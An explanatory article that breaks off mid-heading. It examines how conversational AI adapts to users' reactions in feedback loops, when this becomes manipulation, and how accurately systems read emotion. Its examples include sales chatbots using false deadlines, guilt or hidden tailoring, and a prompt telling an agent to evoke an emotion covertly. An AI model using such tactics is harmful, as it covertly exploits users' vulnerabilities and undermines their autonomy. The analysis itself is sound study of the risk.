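# Conversational AI That Adapts to Users' Reactions in Real Time, and the Risk of Manipulation

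## How a conversational system can respond to a user's reactions

A conversational system is a computer program that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language, such as a customer-service chatbot, voice assistant, tutoring program or companion app. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. These systems can adapt to a user's reactions. If a student writes that an explanation made no sense, the system can give a simpler one, and if a shopper balks at a price, it can mention a discount. The system acts, observes the user's reaction and uses it to choose its next action, a cycle engineers call a feedback loop.

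A system that adapts to a user's reactions can help a student who wants to learn, but a company can use the same method to stop a customer from leaving. Researchers and lawmakers therefore discuss this kind of adaptation in connection with manipulation, which is roughly influence that covertly bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

Work on computers that respond to users' emotions predates language models. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, Rosalind Picard defined the term as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She imagined a computer piano teacher that would set harder exercises for a pupil who was playing well and enjoying it, and slow down for one who was making mistakes and growing frustrated. She treated emotion as a hidden state that a computer could estimate from observable evidence, such as the inflection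 of a voice. The worst outcome she foresaw from machines that recognise and induce emotion was malicious manipulation, but this did not worry her much because cinema, marketing and politics already manipulated emotions. Her book, also titled *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), changed the last part of the definition to "deliberately influences". *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) described a text-only agent that assessed users' frustration and responded with sympathy. In a test with 70 people, the behaviour of those who had used the agent suggested a significant drop in frustration compared with two control conditions, even though the agent could not fix the cause of their frustration.

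### The four parts of the loop

A thermostat is a standard example of feedback control. It measures the temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) applies the same model to conversation, with the user in place of the house and a sponsor's aims in place of the set temperature. The agent tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats, much as a salesperson changes approach when a customer hesitates. The paper forecasts what companies would build and reports no measurements. Unlike temperature, doubt and interest can't be measured directly, so a conversational loop needs a fourth part that guesses the user's state from their reactions.

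1. Sensing. The system registers a signal, meaning anything observable that it treats as evidence of a reaction, such as a phrase, a pause or a frown.
2. State inference. From the signal the system derives a guess about what the user feels, believes or intends.
3. Choice. The system selects or composes its next message in the light of that guess.
4. The objective. This is whatever the makers built, instructed or trained the system to achieve. It is less a step in time than the standard by which one possible message counts as better than another.

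In *Aura*, Schuchert and Holz (2026) present a program that explains easily confused concepts. A webcam films the user's face while the answer appears on the screen. A neural network scores the video for seven categories of expression, including surprise and anger, and the program converts the scores into probabilities that the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It can then continue as before or switch to one of five styles: an analogy, a concrete example, a sympathetic acknowledgement, a summary, or simpler language. For each action a, it sums b(s) × Q(s, a) over the four states, where b(s) is the current probability that the user is in state s and Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of taking action a in that state. It chooses the action with the highest total.

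Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program estimates a 0.7 chance that the user is confused and a 0.3 chance that she is engaged. Giving a concrete example has a value of 10 if she is confused and 2 if she is engaged, while continuing has values of 1 and 8 respectively. Weighted by those chances, the example scores 7.6 and continuing scores 3.1, so the program switches to an example at the next sentence boundary. In the actual program, the values come from a reward function that Schuchert and Holz wrote, which gives points for an engaged user, penalties for the three other states and a small penalty for any intervention. The function uses engagement as a proxy for learning, which it does not measure.

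In a trial of Aura, 20 participants spent an average of 73 seconds per task interacting with it, compared with 100 seconds with Llama-3, the same underlying model without adaptation, and 93 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Quiz accuracy was about 90 per cent with all three. Participants rated their gain in understanding higher with Aura than with plain Llama-3, but not reliably higher than with GPT-4o. They knew about the camera, but none noticed that the answers were adapting partway through.

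It is hard to say how much the choice step contributed. The trial had no condition in which the same changes of style came at random moments, so the time saved may be due as much to shorter, plainer writing as to reading faces. There is a similar uncertainty about an emotional-support agent that Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested for two weeks with 19 people. The agent estimated the user's emotional state and then picked one of four kinds of help: changing the situation, shifting attention, rethinking the problem, or calming the reaction. People's feelings improved by about the same amount whichever kind they got. That could mean that the choice made no difference or that the agent matched each kind of help to the right occasion, and only assigning the help at random could show which explanation is right.

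### Signals, and which of them reach a text chatbot

In an ordinary text chatbot, much of what the user does while writing a message never reaches the language model.

| Source | Examples | In an ordinary text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | Objections, corrections, thanks, a change of subject | Yes, the model receives them directly |
| Typing rhythm and pauses | A long delay, a deleted draft | Only if the application records them and passes them on |
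| Voice | Pitch, pace, loudness, a sigh | No |
| Face and eyes | A frown, a smile, gaze, pupil size | No, this takes a camera |
| Physiological sensors | Heart rate, breathing | No, this takes a wearable or other sensor |
| Ratings | Thumbs up or down, a score out of five | The operator may collect them; the model sees them only if the software adds them to its input |
| Leaving | A goodbye, a closed window, no return visit | A typed goodbye reaches the model; a silent exit shows up only in the operator's logs |

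Picard distinguished signals that people give in passing, such as a brow furrowed at the third line of a label, from signals that interrupt them, such as a questionnaire at the end. The furrowed brow appears when the trouble occurs and takes no effort. It may also be involuntary, and Picard thought people should remain free to hide their expressions or refuse sensing altogether.

A system that accepts speech does not necessarily use tone of voice. Quan and colleagues' agent let users speak, but it converted their speech to text before estimating emotion, so a weary "I'm fine" and a cheerful one produced the same input. The signals a system receives also depend partly on how it handled earlier ones, because users can adjust to it. One participant softened her wording because the agent had interpreted her feelings as far too extreme, and another learned to state emotions outright.

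A conversational system can also ask for information that users haven't volunteered. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a social media feed learns from people's choices among the items it displays, whereas an assistant can ask users what they want or worry about and get an answer.

### Adapting without an emotion detector

A language model can adapt to typed reactions with no emotion detector attached. Every reply depends on the text of the conversation so far. If that text includes "I suppose so, but it's a lot of money", the hesitation is already in the input, and replies that address it become more probable. No component has to produce the label "hesitant" first. (European Union law makes something of this difference, since its definition of an emotion recognition system covers biometric data and leaves out the meaning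 of typed words.)

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, suggest that models learn to represent a writer's emotional state because it helps them predict human writing. A frustrated customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, looked for such representations in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. This gave a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then gave the model messages that named no feeling. A message from someone with an eviction notice and no savings activated the pattern for "desperate". When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller,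 the activity shifted as the dose became dangerous.

The model also represented the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. These representations were mostly local, following the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the team found no clear sign of a lasting record of anyone's mood. A model can work without such a record because the earlier messages stay in its input and it can use them again for each reply. Much of the test material was machine-written, so the experiments are better evidence that these representations exist than that they work the same way with real users.

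The evidence is more disputed for lasting traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of an open chat model and recovered the user's age, gender, education and social status with high accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, objected that a probe's score means little without knowing how well the wording of the conversation predicts the same attributes, and found that wording alone does almost as well. The scores therefore do not establish that the model represents its user. Chen and colleagues also reported a result that Garg's comparison does not address. When they pushed the internal activity towards low social status and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot stopped suggesting direct flights and said none were available.

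### One hesitation under two objectives

Suppose a company sells photo-editing software for $12 a month. A visitor tells the chatbot on its website, "It looks good, I guess, but I'll have to think about the price."

The signal is the phrase "I guess" together with her mention of price. She also waited forty seconds before sending the message, but this chatbot receives only the text. She may be unable to afford it, doubt that she would use it enough, or want a polite way out. Most probably, she is interested but doubts that it is worth the price. So far, the chatbot's guess would be the same whatever the company wanted from the conversation.

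If the chatbot's objective is to help a user decide whether to buy a photo-editing subscription, a good next message settles her doubt. The chatbot asks how often she edits photos. She answers that she does it about twice a year, after holidays. The chatbot replies that the free version covers that much and that the subscription would probably waste her money.

If the objective is instead to close the sale, the same guess leads the chatbot to offer a 30 per cent discount that ends tonight. She writes that she should ask her partner first. The chatbot takes this new signal to mean that she is probably about to leave, so it proposes a free trial month that turns into a paid subscription unless she cancels. It responds to each reaction by removing a reason to leave, without finding out whether she needs the product. Whether this amounts to manipulation depends on facts such as whether the discount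 really ends tonight, and on which account of manipulation one accepts. The two objectives need not conflict, since the sale might help a visitor who edits photos every day.

An operator can set a general-purpose model's objective in a few sentences of plain language, and can hide that objective from the user. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent whose task is to evoke a chosen emotion in the user. The agent must steer the conversation towards whatever is likely to trigger the emotion, and must never mention which emotion it is trying to evoke.

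### Context, memory and weights

The visitor's hesitation can have effects in three places, which Li and colleagues are careful to keep apart.

One way a conversational system can respond to a user's reactions is through the current context, the text the model processes when it composes a reply. A user's remark about a price, for example, becomes part of that text and affects the next message. Nonverbal signals can be added too. In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) ran commercial face-reading software during a chat, averaged its noisy output over time, and had a program write the resulting emotional description into the model's instructions, without changing the model. Their pilot had only five participants, but it shows that this step requires little engineering.

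A system can also store information from one conversation for use in later ones. After each evening session, Quan and colleagues' agent wrote a note of at most 150 words summarizing recurring themes, its own wrong guesses, the user's corrections and the results of earlier advice. It used this note in later estimates. A sales chatbot with such a memory might record that a visitor worries about price and open with an offer next month. Rosenberg expected systems to go further and track which kinds of argument work best on each person.

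The last is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns any input into a reply. An ordinary conversation does not change them. However, a developer can collect ratings, purchases or whole conversations and use them afterwards to train a new version. Training pushes this version to increase a score, called the reward, which it earns for replies that users responded to well. If discounts often preceded a sale, and the sale earned the reward, the new version would offer discounts more readily to everyone, including people who had never hesitated. Li and colleagues explicitly do not assume that every assistant learns in this way. Aura swaps small sets of additional weights in and out while it writes, selecting them according to the user's face, but Schuchert and Holz trained those sets beforehand, and the conversation does not change them.

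### Live adaptation and static personalisation

Live adaptation means changing what the system says during a conversation in response to signals from that conversation. Static personalisation means tailoring messages to facts known in advance, such as age or party membership. A chatbot that greets every student with a student price is using static personalisation, because it would send the same message to a student who was delighted and to one who was about to leave.

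Real systems often combine information known in advance with live reactions. Quan and colleagues' support agent started from an interview that each participant gave on joining, then worked from what the person wrote that day. Its memory notes fall between the two, because a reaction recorded last week is known in advance this week. A model's guess about someone's age from the wording of the chat also falls in between, because age is a fixed trait but the model picks up the evidence for it during the conversation.

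A researcher who gives a model each participant's age and politics, then measures how persuasive its messages are, has tested static personalisation rather than live adaptation. To isolate the effect of live adaptation, the researcher has to compare a system that responds to people's replies with an otherwise identical system whose messages do not depend on those replies.

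## The theory of why a feedback loop could manipulate

### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg is concerned with epistemic agency, a person's control over his or her own beliefs. A system that repeatedly tries to influence a person, observes the reaction and adjusts should gradually find what works on that person, even if its first guess was poor. Language models can now do this in ordinary dialogue, and the companies that operate them often hold data on people's interests and values, which helps with the first guess. Corporate sponsors and governments would like such agents to promote their aims. He concludes that, unless regulators step in, people will have seemingly casual conversations with agents that pursue a third party's aim and get better at it as they talk.

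Rosenberg compares today's social media campaigns to buckshot fired at a broad group, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles, which correct their course in flight. One objection is that human salespeople have always read emotions and changed tactics. Rosenberg replies that software can detect facial movements, changes in complexion and pupil dilations too slight for a person to see. Another objection is that an agent might just be a worse salesperson. He replies that companies will probably train agents in sales tactics and psychology, and that in 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego. Neither reply settles much, because software can detect a dilated pupil without knowing what caused it, and Stratego has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a conversation about buying a car.

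Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, extends the argument to glasses that blend computer-generated objects into the wearer's view of a real place. He imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is wearing such glasses and thinking of buying a car. While the man looks away, the system adds a lifelike couple at the next table. They make small talk until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, then say how happy they are with their new car. They talk more about performance when he perks up at a remark about the engine, and drop the subject of the sound system when his attention fades.

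The man in this scene supplies the signals without joining the conversation, and he does not know that anyone is trying to influence him. A customer who talks to a shop's chatbot at least knows whose chatbot it is. The scene is imaginary, and it assumes that a system could tell from the man's face in a café that he is interested in an engine, when he might equally be reacting to his coffee. Rosenberg is more afraid of propaganda and disinformation delivered in the same way than of skilful upselling, which he does not regard as a threat to society. His main remedy is a ban on feedback loops that optimise persuasion.

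### How far a person resembles a thermostat

Both of Rosenberg's papers rest on a comparison with a thermostat, which does show why feedback is useful. A thermostat has no model of the walls or the weather, yet it works in both a draughty cottage and a new flat because it keeps acting until the measured temperature matches the set one. Likewise, an agent that kept changing its approach until a customer agreed could succeed without any theory of why she agreed.

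The comparison is loose in other respects. A thermostat's target and measurement are both temperatures, so if the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees. A sales agent's target may be that a person buys a car, while its measurement is that he smiled at a joke about parking. These have no common unit, so the agent can't subtract one from the other. It has to guess how close the person is to buying and whether the last message moved him closer. The purchase is the only unambiguous measurement, and it comes late if it comes at all.

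Heating warms every house, but a discount may persuade one customer and make another wonder what is wrong with the product. A controller that cannot predict which way its action will push can increase the error it is meant to reduce. Unlike houses, people also have their own aims, and they notice pressure, hide their reactions, or leave the conversation. A shopper who discovers that hesitation produces discounts will start to hesitate on purpose, which makes it hard to say whether the system is controlling the shopper or the shopper is controlling the system.

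A person's beliefs also change for reasons outside the conversation. Li and colleagues describe someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues think conversational AI could link observation and influence more closely than a social media feed does, because it can write a new answer to each objection, understand and remember the reasons a person gives, and use them when discussing other parts of that person's life. They call this a hypothesis about what the design makes possible and do not claim to have measured it.

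### What a signal is worth

To illustrate how much feedback could add, suppose that half of the hesitant visitors to the photo-editing company's website are worried about the price, and the other half doubt that they would use the software enough. The chatbot has two appeals, a discount for those worried about price and a demonstration on ordinary phone pictures for the doubters. Suppose also that an appeal that matches the visitor's concern produces a sale 30% of the time, and a mismatched one 10% of the time.

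Without feedback, the chatbot cannot tell the two kinds of visitors apart. Whichever appeal it uses matches half of them, so it makes a sale in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20% of conversations.

Now give it a signal that identifies the visitor's kind correctly with probability q. It uses the matching appeal with probability q and the wrong one with probability 1 − q, so the success rate is

q × 30% + (1 − q) × 10% = 10% + 20% × q.

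At q = 0.8 the sales rate is 26%, or 260 sales per thousand visitors instead of 200. At q = 0.5 the signal is no better than chance, and the rate falls to 20%. Below 0.5 the chatbot would sell more by ignoring the signal. A perfect signal gives only 30%, because most visitors turn down even an appeal that suits them.

If m is the success rate of a matched appeal and n that of a mismatched one, the gain from feedback is (m − n) × (q − 0.5). The first factor is how much matching the appeal to the person raises the success rate. If visitors respond equally well to either appeal, m equals n and the gain is zero however good the signal is. Feedback also adds nothing if everyone prefers the same appeal. If the discount worked on 30% of all visitors and the demonstration on 10%, the company could reach 30% by offering everyone the discount, without observing anybody.

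The two kinds of visitor may also not be equally common. If nine in ten worry about price, offering everyone the discount succeeds 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28% of the time. Following a signal that is right 80% of the time would succeed only 26% of the time, so the company would lose sales by relying on it. A signal that sounds accurate may therefore be no more useful than a sensible guess.

Repeating the cycle helps somewhat, because a refusal gives the chatbot some information about the visitor. If the two groups are again equal in number and the chatbot offers every visitor the discount, about 56% of those who refuse are doubters, because the discount has already won over more of the people who worried about price. If a second attempt works as well as a first, switching to the demonstration succeeds with about 21% of the remaining visitors, and repeating the discount with about 19%. The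 difference is small because a bare "no" is a weak signal. To do much better, the chatbot needs the visitor to give a reason.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the appeals are honest, for example whether or not the discount really ends tonight. The same figures could describe a helpline for smokers, half of whom respond to arguments about health and half to arguments about money. In that case, a rise from 20% to 26% would be good news. To judge a real system, one needs to find out how good its signal is and how much people differ in what moves them, which determine how much the loop adds. One also needs to find out what the system's objective is, which the formula does not include.

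### Hidden influence and exploited weaknesses

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of manipulation by digital technology. It defines manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Vulnerabilities include mental shortcuts that most people share, such as following the crowd, as well as an individual's particular fears and circumstances.

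This definition separates manipulation from two open forms of influence: rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine, and coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also use true statements. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist's advertisement. On a health website where people look for a doctor, it only informs them. But if the advertiser shows it to people who seem from their data to be depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst, it manipulates them, even if the wording is the same.

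In the photo-editing case, a false deadline is manipulation on this account because it plants a false belief to hurry the visitor. A genuine discount is harder to classify. She can see the offer, and a lower price is a good reason to buy for someone worried about the price. She probably also knows that a company's chatbot is there to sell, but she could not easily discover that the words "I guess" triggered the offer. Still, concern about spending money is sensible and hardly a weakness, so the honest discount is probably not manipulation on this account. If the chatbot had instead learned that she gives in when tired and held the offer back until midnight, the case would look much like the psychiatrist's advertisement, even though every word would be true.

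A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a borderline case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues list such trials among the design tricks that steer users against their own interests, but they add that some of these tricks are too open to count as manipulation. They also allow that manipulation may come in degrees.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Susser and colleagues consider people who use technology to manipulate other people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that might learn to manipulate although nobody designed them to. It describes four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than proposing a single definition, and discusses how one could measure each.

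A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to look for such incentives is to diagram the system's decisions, what they affect, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. For a chatbot whose training rewards sales, the path runs from its message to the visitor's confidence, then to the purchase and the reward. The system may not act on such an incentive. Training over longer periods gives it more scope to influence people, since a month of messages might get someone addicted even though no single message can.

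Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about machine minds and does not excuse the designers. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a chatbot stopped offering discounts once they no longer led to sales, this would suggest that it had been offering them to make sales. However, researchers have not agreed on a test, and the relevant calculations inside a language model are hard to inspect.

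Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. In their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully accept it and coercion if they don't. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable measure, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

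Whether a message harmed someone depends on what would have happened without it. The sale leaves the visitor paying for software she hardly opens if she edits photos twice a year, but it benefits her if she edits every day. The comparison is harder for opinions and preferences, because these change anyway and people disagree politically about which changes are for the worse. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always does some harm to a person's way of making decisions, even when the result is good for her, but that a large enough benefit may justify it.

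By Carroll and colleagues' four properties, a sales-trained chatbot that offers an honest discount has an incentive, may have intent, is partly covert, and harms some visitors while helping others. The properties do not give a single verdict, but an auditor can check each one separately. They are harder to apply in the common case where a company takes a general-purpose model and merely instructs it to close sales. If no part of the model's training rewarded sales, the model has no incentive in this sense, although the company plainly does. To address this, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing incentive and intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects.

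### Open manipulation and indifference to reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and it places the hidden-influence view in the bypassing-reason group. The view's main difficulty is with tactics such as nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. A chatbot might tell the departing visitor how disappointed it is after all the help it has given her. She may see what it is doing, feel guilty and stay anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the tactic, but it is odd to call the attempt a failure if the guilt makes her stay.

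In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk raises another objection to the view that manipulation must be successfully hidden. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. On this view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer, even though he did just what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Whether he manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert his customers are, and the natural remedy would be to educate customers instead of restraining salesmen.

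Klenk proposes identifying manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. In his view, someone manipulates if he wants another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons for doing so to that person. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this the indifference view because his earlier term, carelessness, suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully.

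A chatbot whose feedback loop keeps whatever raises sales will choose between a true fact and a false deadline by how well each has worked. By Klenk's test, it acts manipulatively even when it offers an honest discount, because it would have made the offer whether or not the offer gave the visitor a good reason to buy. The test also counts much ordinary advertising as manipulative. Klenk can accept this because he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition, and he counts much of what parents do with small children as manipulation too. The test can be applied in practice by examining whether a system's objective gives any weight to users' having good reasons for what they do.

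It is less clear whether software can be indifferent in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases. It might end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm only does something resembling manipulation, or that the fault lies with designers who did not take enough care to prevent it. The last answer seems the most useful for a commercial chatbot, because the designers could have acted differently.

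### Adapting as ordinary good conversation

Adapting to a listener's reactions is arguably not manipulative in itself. A teacher who sees blank faces tries another explanation, and a doctor who notices a patient flinch at a statistic asks what he is afraid of. Ignoring these reactions would make them worse at their jobs without showing more respect for the listener's judgement. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes manipulativeness as going too far in influencing others, and the vice at the opposite extreme as withholding advice that could help. Rosenberg concedes part of the point when he writes that people "usually just call it" a conversation, referring to the cycle he describes. He also accepts that a tutor or assistant could build rapport by copying a user's speech rhythm and gestures.

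Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such a program is useful only if it changes what students believe, and a student can consent to this, just as someone can ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. If all intentional influence were defined as manipulation, the program would count as manipulative along with the false deadline.

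Adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. If the chatbot that pushed a subscription on the visitor still adapted to her reactions but had a different objective, it would tell her that the free version is enough. And a website that shows all its visitors the same false countdown manipulates many of them without adapting to any. The fault must therefore lie in the objective or in the concealment.

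Rosenberg's best answer is that conversations between people are more equal. A customer can read the salesman's face while he reads hers. An artificial agent may have a record of her past reactions, while the emotions she sees in its face are simulated. The platform can learn from every conversation she has, even if she believes she is talking to several different characters. The agent can also cite more facts than she could check, and she may defer to it because she thinks it is smarter than she is. These differences are real, but some also exist between doctors and patients. Society deals with the doctor's advantage by imposing duties on doctors rather than asking them to stop watching how patients react. So the inequality is a better argument for imposing duties on whoever runs the agent than for treating adaptation as wrong.

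Defenders of adaptation are right that the wrong lies in the objective, but a feedback loop can make a bad objective more dangerous. A manager who writes a false deadline into a chatbot's script has made a decision and can answer for it, whereas a loop that tries variations and keeps the successful ones may end up pressuring lonely customers without anyone having chosen that. Such pressure is also harder for outsiders to notice. Any journalist can find a countdown that appears to every visitor, but a tailored exchange, as Li and colleagues point out, may be visible mainly to the user and the provider.

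### Whether accurate prediction would itself reduce autonomy

A system that recognizes emotions poorly cannot detect whether an attempt to manipulate someone has worked. Researchers try to make such systems more accurate, but Lydia Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that success would create a new danger, because the systems would then know too much about people's emotions.

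She argues that suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's behaviour and emotions, including by causing emotions. Emotion influences deliberation, by which she means reflecting on one's own motives and checking them against one's beliefs and desires, so AI systems can interfere with deliberation. In her view, people can be called autonomous because they have the capacity to deliberate, so such systems can also restrict their autonomy. The claim that emotion influences deliberation does not depend on one theory of emotion. On some theories, a moral judgement is itself an emotion, and reasoning only supplies a justification afterwards. On others, emotions make people aware of what they value. On both kinds of theory, someone who controls a person's emotions can influence their decisions.

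Farina illustrates this with a platform whose recommender system is designed to increase screen time. The system has learned that a certain user stays longer when she is angry, and which articles make her angry, so it shows her those. Farina argues that the absence of force does not show that her choice to read them was free, because psychological experiments have found that people's surroundings can shape what they do without their noticing.

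This argument depends mainly on the power to cause emotions, because predicting them does not by itself reduce anyone's freedom. A woman who can tell when her brother is about to lose his temper has not made him less free, and he may be glad of a warning. Farina agrees that an application could help people in this way if they wanted to control an emotion. She is troubled by cases in which users would not consent, do not know that the system is reading their emotions, or do not know what it does with the results. Her view is close to that of Susser and colleagues, who also attribute the damage to autonomy to influence that people cannot see and therefore cannot assess.

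Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped their choices, and prompts them to reconsider. A user named Cordula drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses all of it. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous by the usual philosophical standards, but that the app has manipulated her because it has so much power over her life. If they are right, showing that a technology manipulates people is not enough to show that it makes them less autonomous. But Cordula chose an app that openly does what she wanted, so one could say that it influenced her heavily without manipulating her.

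According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss holds that manipulation normally leaves the choice with the person, and that an autonomous person need not object to all of it, since courtship involves a good deal. Those who think manipulation undermines autonomy reply that people with false beliefs, or under pressure, are less able to reach the ends they have chosen, even if the choice is still formally theirs. The effect on autonomy can also seem mixed, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later gives her far more control over her life. One can say that the teacher briefly reduced the student's autonomy but increased it overall, which would explain why an honest conversation would still have been better.

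The amount of autonomy a person would lose to an accurate system also depends on how reliably an emotion leads to an action. In the photo-editing example, seven in ten visitors remained unpersuaded even with a perfect signal. Farina likewise claims only that such manipulation is possible for some people in some cases, and accepts that others will resist it.

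## How accurately systems can read a user's state

How much a feedback loop adds to a system's influence depends partly on how often the system reads the user correctly. To measure this, researchers compare the system's guesses with a reference they call the ground truth. No instrument measures feelings accurately enough to provide one, so researchers use what people report about themselves, what observers think they feel, or what a situation would normally make them feel, such as fear at the sight of a snake. A system can agree well with observers but poorly with the people being observed, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which ground truth was used.

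### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression. A scowl reveals anger only if people usually scowl when angry, which the review calls reliability, and rarely scowl when not angry, which it calls specificity.

Reliability was low. The largest analysis in the review combined 47 studies that recorded the faces of 3,599 participants during emotional episodes. The expected expression appeared in 19% of episodes on average, and in no more than 25% for any one emotion. Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies reported how often an expression appeared without its emotion, but some results suggest that it is also low. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile that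 supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, while Scientific American's *Darwin Was Wrong* gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures. A hypothetical example, which uses the 25% figure and otherwise invented numbers, shows how often a program could be wrong if it reported anger at every scowl. A camera records a customer at 2,000 moments. She is angry at 100 of them and scowls at 25 of those. She also scowls at 95 (5%) of the other 1,900, because she is concentrating or has the sun in her eyes. The program would be wrong in 95 of its 120 reports of anger, and it would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. A scowl would still be some evidence of anger, since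 it raises the chance that she is angry from 5% to about 21%.

Culture and context change what a face means. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face, the supposed expression of fear, as a threat. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario.

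Software that reads faces has to detect facial movements before it can infer emotions. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed photographs. In a 2017 competition on less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 scores were below 0.65. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the program finds). Detection has probably improved since then, but detecting a lowered eyebrow does not establish why the person lowered it.

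Newer models take in video, sound and text together. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports that general-purpose models trail systems built specifically to recognise emotion in video. Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted to emotional material, narrows the gap. On DFEW, a collection of labelled video clips, its accuracy averaged about 46% across seven emotion categories before training on that collection and 64% after. Either way, it almost never recognised the hardest category.

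Even a perfect score on such a test would only show that a model agrees with the labels. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) scores captions on whether the emotion they describe matches the visible facial expression and body language. A caption that calls a smiling woman happy could get full marks even if she is smiling to hide her embarrassment. This is a reasonable way to test descriptions of pictures, but it doesn't measure what the woman feels.

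### Voices and bodily sensors

Voices vary within each emotion as much as faces do, according to Scientific American's article. An angry caller may shout or go very quiet, and a caller who shouts may only have a bad line. Two of the standard tests that include speech use actors. IEMOCAP records them in scripted and improvised scenes, and MELD uses dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*. Scores on these tests probably overstate how well a system would do in a call centre, because actors try to make emotions audible, while customers may try to hide them.

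A wearable device can record heart rate or skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. These measurements are more objective than an observer's opinion of a face because nobody has to judge whether, for example, a heart rate went up. But someone still has to interpret the change, since a faster pulse could come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs.

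Barrett and colleagues concluded that no bodily measure, alone or in combination, reliably distinguished one emotion from another. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Studies often find patterns of bodily or brain activity that separate emotions, but the patterns change from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and sample the same population. Barrett and colleagues allow that the instruments may be too crude, or that the body's response depends on the situation in ways nobody has worked out. A sensor might still be useful without identifying an emotion. For example, a trial of a tutor that adapts to EEG can show whether students learn more without establishing what they felt.

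### Emotion in writing

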